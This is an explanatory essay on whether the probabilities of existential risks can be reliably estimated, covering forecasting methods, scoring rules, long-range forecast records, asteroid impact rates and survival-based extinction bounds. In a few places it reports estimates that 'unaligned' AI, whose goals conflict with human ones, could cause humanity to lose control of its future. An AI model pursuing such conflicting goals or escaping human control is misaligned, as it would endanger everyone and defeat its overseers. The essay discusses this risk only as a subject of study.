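# Whether the probability of distant existential risks can be reliably estimated, and what follows for acting in the present

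## What an existential risk is and what the dispute is about

An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Common examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Research on such dangers has grown over the last two decades, and some researchers in the field believe that reducing them should be among humanity's first priorities. A common reply is that nobody can say how probable these catastrophes are or steer the distant future, so people would do better to work on problems where they can foresee what their efforts will achieve.

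Parts of this reply may well be right, but its strength depends a good deal on what one means by its terms, especially "distant" and "probability," which people use in more than one way.

### Existential and global catastrophic risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential risk is the danger that such a catastrophe happens. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since a species that dies out also loses its potential.

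Both definitions cover outcomes other than extinction. One of Greaves's examples is an all-out nuclear war that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. Humanity survives but loses most of what it might have become. Writers disagree about how broad the category should be, but few would exclude this case.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term for a danger of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Proposed thresholds vary. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17 and 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of everyone alive, so it was a global catastrophe by the lower threshold but not by the higher one. It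 was not an existential catastrophe by any definition, because humanity recovered. Bostrom calls such disasters "endurable", but adds that they may still be horrible. The distinction matters for estimating probabilities because history contains several global catastrophes and no existential one.

### Three senses of "distant"

A danger can be distant because it is far in the future. The sun is slowly brightening and will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that by then humans may have adapted or spread beyond the Earth.

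A danger can also be distant in the sense that it is improbable, even if it could happen soon. Astronomers have traced the paths of about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the resulting estimate for an impact in the coming century as 1 in 120,000. Such an impact could come as easily in ten years as in ninety.

Finally, the event may be near and not especially improbable, while most of what it would destroy lies far in the future. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human ones). If he is roughly right, these are dangers for people now alive and their children. They seem remote because of how much is at stake, which includes every later generation. Greaves regards this as typical of existential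 catastrophes, in which most of the loss is spread over the whole future that would otherwise have followed.

Most published estimates concern dangers within the next century or so, which are distant only in that they are improbable or that their consequences would reach far into the future. Aird (2020) compiled a database of estimates of existential risk, and its main table lists twelve for the total risk from all causes. Seven cover the present century or the next hundred years, and an eighth is an annual rate as of 2009. Of the other four, one covers five centuries, one covers thousands to millions of years, and two have no stated end date. The seven include Ord's overall estimate of about 1 in 6 and the median answer of 19% that participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave for extinction before 2100.

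This partly weakens a familiar objection. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people make about AI risk, reports the objection that if the danger is centuries away, action now will hardly influence the outcome, and people in the future will be better placed to deal with it. That is reasonable when the danger is the sun, but it is a poor reason to leave a possible catastrophe in the 2050s to people in the 2300s. But the dates in these estimates reflect only the periods the estimators considered. Someone who thinks the dangerous technologies are themselves centuries away will reject both the dates and the percentages, and can still raise the objection.

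### Credence, frequency and the length of the period

The figure for asteroids has a different basis from the figure for AI. The asteroid figure comes from counting objects and working out their orbits, so it is close to a frequency, meaning how often events of a certain kind occur. There is no frequency for machines destroying the civilisation that built them, because there are no past cases to count. Ord's 1 in 10 is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. He warns readers not to take his numbers as completely objective, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude".

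A credence need not be arbitrary. Greaves distinguishes the credence a person happens to have from the evidential probability, which is roughly the credence that the person's evidence supports, even if it is hard to work out. New evidence can therefore give people good reason to revise a credence even when the frequency of extinction has not changed. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) lowered his assessment of the danger from climate change as carbon emissions came under better control and scientists learned more about how strongly the climate responds to them. He raised his assessment of the danger from nuclear war after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

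The complaint that nobody can estimate these probabilities can mean two things. It may mean that there is no frequency to measure, which is true of unprecedented dangers. Or it may mean that the available evidence does not favour any credence over any other, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument.

A probability also means little until one knows the period it covers. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *p* in every year, provided that none has happened before. The chance of getting through *n* years is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

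1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the annual risk stays at 0.1%, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Adding up the hundred yearly risks gives 10%, which is slightly too high because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. An annual risk of 0.2% gives about 18% over a century, and an annual risk of 0.1% gives about 63% over a thousand years.

Comparing estimates without first converting them to the same period can mislead. Aird's database includes John Leslie's 1996 estimate of a 30% or greater risk of extinction over five centuries, and Wells's 2009 estimate of 0.3 to 0.4% a year. Leslie's figure is much larger as stated, but over one century his 30% becomes about 7%, while the middle of Wells's range becomes nearly 30%.

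The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which may be badly wrong for new technologies. Ord got his 10% figure for AI by multiplying two estimates: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to keep control of its future. Restating this as roughly 0.1% a year would be misleading, because Ord thinks the danger is concentrated around a single transition. A few years could therefore be very dangerous even if the average risk over the century is low.

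### Expected value and longtermism

The usual argument for taking a probability of 1 in 1,000, or even one in a million, seriously appeals to expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In an invented example, a programme lowers the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so counting only them, the programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If ten trillion more people would live in later ages if humanity survived, counting them as well adds another ten million lives, even though the probability is the same.

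This is the arithmetic behind Greaves's remark that even a tiny reduction in the probability of such catastrophes could plausibly score very highly. It requires an estimate for the one in a million and grounds for thinking that survival this century would lead to those ten trillion lives. A sceptic may refuse to grant either.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most of all, in choosing what to do now. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), its recent defenders all appeal in some way to the scale of that future, most plausibly to the number of people who might live in it. Longtermism and concern about existential risk often go together, but neither requires the other. A longtermist may prefer to build more stable institutions, shape moral values or speed up economic growth. Someone with no interest in the far future can still object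 to extinction because it would kill everyone now alive, which is what the 8,000 lives in the example stand for.

### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the case for attending to the present runs as follows.

1. Guidance: we should act on what we can reliably estimate and reliably affect.
2. Estimation: nobody can reliably estimate the probability of distant catastrophes.
3. Influence: nobody can reliably affect the far future.
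4. Conclusion: we should therefore act for the present.

Few critics assert all of this at once. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Christian Tarsney examines the argument that if people are bad enough at predicting the long-term effects of their choices, near-term effects might mainly determine what they ought to do, even if the far future is overwhelmingly important. *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* describes an "intractability objection" that also grants the importance of the long-term future and denies only that anyone can reliably affect it. Both arguments concern people's influence on the far future and leave open whether anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe in the next few decades.

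The claims about estimation and influence are independent, although people often conflate them. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), a paper on research priorities in AI ethics, lists beliefs about our ability to forecast and influence the future as one source of disagreement. It quotes a sceptic who asks how anybody can productively worry about a planet nobody has set foot on. The question could mean that nobody knows what the problem will be, or that nobody can do anything about it yet.

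Cases outside AI show that being able to estimate a risk is different from being able to affect it. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that supernovae or gamma-ray bursts close enough to damage the Earth's ozone layer happen once every 250 to 500 million years, which is a usable estimate, but nobody can prevent them. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life, and which might therefore escape immune systems and predators. There is no track record from which to calculate this danger, but it will not arise if no laboratory makes the organisms. It is still hard to judge whether the benefits of a halt outweigh its drawbacks without some view of the probability.

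The two premises therefore threaten different arguments. If only the influence premise is true, perhaps because foreseeable effects "wash out", fading with time until they no longer count, then the ten trillion later lives no longer support the case for preventing a catastrophe in 2050, but the 8 billion present ones still do. If only the estimation premise is true, work on existential risk is harder to justify whichever lives one counts, but a longtermist could still work on institutions or moral values. Someone who defends preventing extinction for the sake of future generations therefore has to answer both premises, while someone who defends it for the sake of people now alive has to answer only the one about estimation.

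This argument is easily confused with a similar one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about the likelihood of speculative future threats may make poverty, global health and other causes relatively more attractive. A critic who reasons this way thinks the probability is low, which is itself a rough estimate. Someone who holds that nobody can estimate the probability cannot consistently call it low. The two critics may recommend the same causes, but they disagree about whether people can know how likely these threats are.

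Taken literally, the phrase "act for the present" excludes nothing, because all action happens in the present. A donor who pays for an asteroid survey and a donor who pays for malaria nets both spend their money today. The two camps disagree about which effects should guide the spending. At one extreme, Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in an early statement of "strong" longtermism, quoted in Vaden Masrani's *Against longtermism*, that in the first instance one can often ignore all effects within the first hundred or even thousand years, and use short-run effects as little more than tie-breakers. At the other, The Latecomer's *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future* gives no weight to the well-being of anyone alive in a billion years, but still accepts guesses about the next hundred years and perhaps the next thousand. That range covers the period of nearly every estimate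 in Aird's main table.

The two camps may therefore support the same project for different reasons. Faster vaccine development would help in the next ordinary epidemic and might also help in a far worse one. The camps are more likely to disagree over a project such as a sealed refuge whose occupants would rebuild after a collapse, because nearly all of its value depends on a catastrophe that may never happen and on what the survivors' descendants would do.

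## What would make a probability estimate reliable

A single outcome seldom shows whether a probability estimate was reliable. If a forecaster gives a war a 10% chance and the war breaks out, she may have misjudged the danger, or she may have judged it well and an unlikely event happened. People who study forecasting therefore compare many estimates with what happened. Where they cannot do that, they can only examine how the forecaster arrived at the number.

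### Calibration, discrimination and scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20% of the events to which she gives a 20% chance happen, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone takes little skill. Someone who knows that it rains on a fifth of all days can forecast a 20% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

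Scoring rules measure both together. If *f* is the forecast probability, and *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the Brier score is (*f* − *x*)². The logarithmic score is −ln *f* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every question.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer the same ten questions, and two of the ten events happen. Anna gives every event 20%. Ben gives 50% to four events, including the two that happen, and 0% to the other six. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben discriminates. Anna's average Brier score is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04)/10, or 0.16, and Ben's is (4 × 0.25)/10, or 0.10. Their average logarithmic scores are about 0.50 and 0.28. If one of the six events that Ben ruled out had also happened, his Brier score would have doubled to 0.20 and his logarithmic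 score would have been infinite.

Under either rule, forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score this is easy to show. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)².

Forecasters cannot change the first term. The second is the penalty for error, which is tiny for rare events. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to something whose real chance is one in a million exaggerates the danger by a factor of ten thousand, but this worsens her score by only 0.0001 per question on average. Under the logarithmic rule, the same mistake adds a penalty of about 0.01, and the reverse mistake, giving one in a million to something with a real chance of 1%, adds about 0.08.

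### Three ways to justify a number

That weakness is part of a broader case that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made against using estimates of AI extinction in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept such forecasting as an academic activity and largely agree that a unique event can in principle be given a probability. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a number should explain the number to them. They think a forecaster could try to explain it by induction, by deduction or by appeal to her own judgement, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

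An inductive estimate comes from past cases. For example, an insurer predicts a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who make up the reference class. There is never a single correct reference class, but for car insurance the choice may change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to estimate. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, so a forecaster considering a Greek exit had to choose a reference class from among failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions.

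The choice of which cases to count can matter a great deal even when the events are fairly ordinary. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined old forecasts of which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers had asked only about plausible candidates, and over 25 years the answer was yes for 5 of 42 questions, or 12%. If they had asked about all 200 or so states, including Fiji and Iceland, the figure would have been little more than 1%. Either figure would still have been of some use to someone who had no idea whether to expect 1% or 60%.

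Narayanan and Kapoor consider the reference classes people have proposed for AI extinction, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. They argue that none of these shows whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They accept that other forecasts have this problem to some degree, but think it is extreme for AI extinction.

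A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of how the event would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroid impacts as an example where this works, with some help from induction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. Researchers who have tried something similar for AI have mostly estimated how much computation a human-level system would need, often by comparison with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these estimates much less certain than the ones about asteroids, and they point out that the assumptions are irrelevant to loss of control.

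That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a forecaster who cannot give inductive or deductive grounds is asking people to trust her track record. If that record is in other subjects, it supports her estimate only if it is evidence of skill in this one. They imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should become more worried about aliens, because there is no reason to think that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting alien landings.

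This division is perhaps too simple. Many estimates of AI risk mix partial evidence, analogy and judgement, and a forecaster can explain the parts even if the final number remains a judgement. Ord, for instance, multiplied two estimates to get his 10%, and a critic can dispute each separately. This does not justify the number itself in the way Narayanan and Kapoor want. But their argument is a much stronger objection to choosing 10% over 3% than to choosing 10% over one in a billion.

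### How many forecasts it takes to expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, to show that track records cannot help. Each answers a separate set of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows and reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports a probability below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but their answers differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule.

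These figures can be checked. Let *d* be F's expected advantage per question and *v* the variance of a single score, which measures how much scores vary from question to question. The number of questions each forecaster needs is then about

*N* = 1.645² × 2*v* / *d*²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. Under the Brier rule *d* is 0.01³/3, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, and *v* is about 0.039, so *N* comes to about 1.9 trillion. This agrees with the published figure. Under the logarithmic rule *d* is about 0.01²/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and *v* is 0.25, so *N* comes to a little over 2 billion, some twenty times the published figure. The discrepancy arises because Narayanan and Kapoor work out only how fast the number grows as G's floor gets lower, and leave out the constants. Correcting it makes their point stronger, given their set-up.

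But *N* is this large mostly because the set-up gives F and G different questions. Nearly all the variation in their scores comes from chance, in which questions each forecaster gets and which events happen. If F and G answer the same questions, chance affects them equally, and their scores differ only on the 1% of questions where their answers differ. The variance of the difference between their scores on a question then replaces 2*v* in the formula. Under the logarithmic rule, this variance is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and *N* falls to about 108,000. Under the Brier rule, *N* falls to about 81,000.

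These figures are rough. The formula's bell-curve approximation is inaccurate here because, among 108,000 questions, only about five events with a true probability below 1% would be expected to happen. A more careful calculation for the logarithmic rule gives a figure closer to 140,000, which is still thousands of times fewer than 2 billion, and forecasting tournaments do commonly put the same questions to everyone. Only about 1,400 of the 140,000 questions would concern events below 1%, so a tournament made up entirely of such questions could be much smaller.

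A more direct test doesn't require a rival forecaster. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Someone who has given 1% to 300 comparable, independent dangers, none of which has come about, therefore has some evidence that 1% was too high. Equally strong evidence against an estimate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 events, and against one in a million about 3 million. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the difficulty when they call systematic overestimation of tail risks (rare, extreme harms) "simply empirically undetectable", since a few hundred outcomes can provide evidence against a forecaster who keeps saying 1% when the true risk is much lower.

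Nobody can draw up the list of 300 for extinction. The events would have to resemble the danger from advanced AI, or from an engineered pandemic, closely enough that accurate forecasts of them would be evidence of accuracy about that danger. They would also have to be reasonably independent. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warns that long-range forecasts on different topics may go wrong together. For example, the COVID-19 pandemic would have upset many predictions made in 2015. If a hundred forecasts fail for the same reason, they are closer to one test than to a hundred. Scoring rules cannot make up for this lack of comparable events.

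Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, less convincingly, that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite if the event occurs, so they say an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. But if she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or one in a million, her best forecast under either rule is the average of the two, about 0.5%. That is close to the higher end, but it is also her credence that the event will happen, given what she knows, so the rule has not inflated it.

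### Whether skill carries over to rare events

Forecasting skill exists for some kinds of question. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments on world politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his team used them to identify "superforecasters", people with unusually strong records on short-range questions. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the team's average Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were 25 to 70% lower on more than 400 questions than those of several competitors, including a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

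The organisers had picked questions that they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being answered yes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers say there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody had tested this, and that neither they nor their critics know at what point the benefits run out. A superforecaster's record on elections or border clashes is therefore not enough reason to trust her when she puts a risk at 0.1% instead of 3%.

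Defenders of these estimates argue that critics who would abandon them and simply guard against the worst would still have to judge probabilities. Someone can imagine almost any technology ending in disaster, and the defenders mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A society that cannot afford to guard against every imagined disaster has to decide which are too improbable to bother with, whether or not anyone writes down a probability.

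### What explicit numbers are good for

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, makes a related reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that people make claims about the future anyway, in words such as "negligible" or "very unlikely" that different readers understand very differently. A number, she says, makes the claim clearer, lets others see when it changes, and puts the speaker's reputation at stake. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters collectively gave a 34% chance of an invasion before 2023. The figure was 45% by 28 January and rose to 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still publishing articles that said Russia would not invade.

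Forecasters of extinction can be held accountable in the same way only indirectly. Hickman suggests keeping track of who is repeatedly wrong about the near-term progress of AI, and trusting those people less when they say there is nothing to fear. This is reasonable, because if someone's account of the technology keeps failing, others have grounds to doubt conclusions that depend on it. But someone can predict test scores very well and still have no idea whether a far more capable system would be controllable. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a choice between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and those that resolve quickly may be only doubtfully connected to the catastrophe, so they recommend asking some of each.

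Numerical estimates can also be checked for consistency without waiting to see what happens. In one of Hickman's own examples, a person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at about one in a million. That person gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe after it already gives one in 100,000, ten times the person's original total. The error supports her case, since nobody could have caught it if the person had said "very unlikely" throughout. Checking for consistency rules out some bad estimates, but those that remain can still be badly wrong and may still range over several orders of magnitude, as the estimates did in the forecasting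 tournament on existential risk that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

### The record of long-range forecasting

Extinction is difficult to forecast because it is unprecedented and because the forecasts usually cover many decades. Researchers can study the effect of the long period separately by checking old forecasts of more ordinary events, but surprisingly few have done this well. Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and reported in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019) that he could learn little from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters had stated how confident they were, so their calibration could not be assessed. The forecasts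 could also seldom be compared with a simple rival method, which makes it hard to know whether a successful forecast was impressive or easy.

Tetlock's tournaments avoided most of these faults, but their questions usually ran for only one to six months. On questions that stayed open longer, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance roughly 375 days before closing. Superforecasters did much better than chance at that point, and were about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, though the data cannot show whether it does. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* (MichaelDickens, 2025) cites a less encouraging analysis, in which Metaculus forecasts became less accurate as their duration grew.

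The best evidence on longer periods comes from a study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, which in 2022 scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. The 1997 questions covered both the spread of nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change, whether by secession, force or agreement. The average Brier scores for each period were as follows.

| | Nuclear weapons: 5, 10, 25 years | Borders: 5, 10, 25 years |
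|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.15 |
| Giving every case the actual rate of change | 0.02, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.17 |
| Predicting no change | 0.02, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.10, 0.13, 0.23 |

All the forecasters' scores got worse with time, partly because there are more changes to miss in 25 years than in five. A fairer test compares them with a benchmark that applies the actual rate of change to every case, which no forecaster could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, specialists only matched this benchmark at five years but had half its error at 25. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the benchmark's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. Predictability therefore seems to fade at very different rates in different subjects, and expertise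 helped on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came mostly from discrimination, the ability to distinguish countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. Both groups were well calibrated, but over 25 years the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country went nuclear and 9% to the others, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%.

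These results offer little reassurance about forecasts of extinction. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects in which forecasters had a fair chance. They also offered only eleven answers, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, and told people to put zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Because a 1% risk and a one in 10,000 risk would both be recorded as zero, a study of this kind cannot test whether anyone can tell them apart, even if it can show that some people forecast 25 years ahead better than others.

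Only one question concerned a catastrophe, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. In 1997 the specialists in nuclear proliferation gave this an average chance of 5% within ten years, and the other forecasters gave it 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better scores. Had a nuclear war broken out before 2007, the others would have done better, with an average Brier score of 0.73 on the 10- and 25-year questions against the specialists' 0.85. The ranking of the two groups depends on whether a single event happened, and we can't tell from history how close it came to happening. Over a hundred years the two groups' estimates hardly differed, at 40% and 42%, and that question remains open until 2097.

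## Estimates from the historical and geological record

Because humanity has never gone extinct, estimates from the historical and geological record rely on the frequency of smaller disasters and on how long humanity has survived. This evidence can be very good for natural hazards, but it is poor for nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about eighty years.

### Asteroid impacts

Small asteroids hit the Earth often enough for people to count them. In *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, Chow and Brown (2025) used data from US government satellites to identify 14 objects more than about 7.5 metres across that struck the atmosphere between 1994 and 2024, roughly one every two years. The largest exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, and its blast wave injured 1,600 people.

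Larger asteroids are rarer, and over a wide range of sizes their frequency roughly follows a power law. If *R*₀ is the yearly number of impacts by objects larger than *D*₀, the yearly number by objects larger than *D* is

*R* = *R*₀ × (*D*/*D*₀)⁻ᵇ.

The exponent *b* determines how quickly impacts become rarer with size. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (Cheng and Scolnic, 2026) uses values between 1.8 and 2.7 for the Earth, depending on the set of observations. With 2.7, doubling the diameter makes an impact about six and a half times rarer. Extending the curve from Chow and Brown's 14 objects up to a diameter of one kilometre gives an impact about every 1.2 million years with an exponent of 2.7, but every 14,000 years with 1.8.

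An extrapolation this sensitive would be unreliable by itself, but astronomers can also count the large asteroids directly. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of near-Earth asteroids based on telescope surveys, estimates that about 830 are more than a kilometre across. Each has a chance of roughly two in a billion of hitting the Earth in a given year, so one hits about every 640,000 years on average. The steeper curve was therefore right to within a factor of two. The model gives the following averages, from which the chances per century are calculated.

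| Diameter above | Average time between impacts | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 40 years | about 92% |
| 140 metres | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 |
| 1 kilometre | 640,000 years | 1 in 6,400 |
| 5 kilometres | 33 million years | 1 in 330,000 |

The figure for 10 metres is probably wrong. Observed fireballs imply an impact of about this size every two or three years, while telescope surveys imply one every 20 to 40. Chow and Brown tested whether a planet's gravity had recently torn a larger object apart and left a swarm of fragments on course for the Earth, but they found no evidence of this in the last 10,000 years. Cheng and Scolnic put the observed rate at 2 to 21 times the modelled rate. They think comets may account for part of the gap, but its cause remains unknown.

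So even in the best case, two reasonable methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of ten. That difference is for small objects, whose damage is mostly broken windows, and estimates for more dangerous sizes have been fairly stable. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) compares eight estimates made since 1941, nearly all for asteroids larger than about 140 metres. All but one lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. The paper's own estimate is among the higher ones and rests on three hits among 5 million simulated asteroids, so one hit more or fewer would change it by a third. Nugent and colleagues infer from the general agreement that undiscovered asteroids probably move much like the known ones, except for objects from other star systems, which surveys might systematically miss.

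The risk of an impact this century is lower than the long-run frequency, because astronomers have already traced 95% of the asteroids over a kilometre across and none of those has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. If the untraced 5% are typical, the chance of an impact this century falls from 1 in 6,400 to 1 in 128,000, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 120,000.

Neither figure is a probability of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Seth Baum, a risk researcher, would treat any asteroid more than 100 metres across as a potential global catastrophe, because nobody knows how well civilisation would cope. Ord thinks that an asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs, would carry a high risk of human extinction, while other scholars expect some people to survive. Nugent and colleagues point out that there is little data for checking models of the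 global effects. The record is therefore a much better guide to how often asteroids hit the Earth than to how many people would survive a large one.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Recent estimates for one asteroid show how observations can change a probability. Astronomers in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024, and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) lists the published chances of an impact, which rose from 1.2% to 2.3%, then to 2.6%, and reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the agency had never recorded a higher chance of impact for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5% on 19 February and 0.28% on 20 February. The European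 Space Agency, whose own estimate had peaked at 2.8%, put the chance at 0.001% on 25 February.

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as normal, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose the asteroid might cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres across, so the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. Better observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%, although the asteroid has not changed course. When further observations shorten the line enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to zero. About 97 of every hundred asteroids that reach 3% should go on to miss, so the drop does not show that the 3.1% estimate was a mistake.

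For another year, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a chance of hitting the Moon, which NASA (2026) put at 4.3% before the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that these observations reduced the uncertainty in the asteroid's position from 700 to 50 thousandths of an arcsecond, enough to show that it would miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the asteroid cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least a hundred years.

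Astronomers could settle the question because the asteroid follows known laws of motion and they could keep measuring its position, but nobody can measure the course of a future war or technology this way.

### How long humanity has survived

Any list of natural hazards may omit one that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoid this problem in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* by starting from the fact that humanity has survived so far.

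Suppose all natural causes together give humanity a constant extinction rate of *μ* per year. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then e^(−*μt*). The oldest fossils that clearly belong to anatomically modern humans date from about 200,000 years ago. To find the rate at which surviving that long would be a one-in-a-million event, set

e^(−200,000*μ*) = 1/1,000,000.

Taking logarithms gives *μ* = 13.8/200,000, or 0.000069, which is about 1 in 14,000 a year. At any higher rate, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. Ruling out all rates that give survival less than a 10% chance replaces 13.8 with 2.3 and lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000 a year. Dating humanity's origin earlier lowers both limits.

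| Starting point | Years survived | Limit at 10% | Limit at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Possible modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. They also do not mean the chance of a rate above 1 in 14,000 is only one in a million, since that depends on how plausible such a rate was to begin with. But only someone who started out almost certain of a high rate would still believe in it after seeing the fossils.

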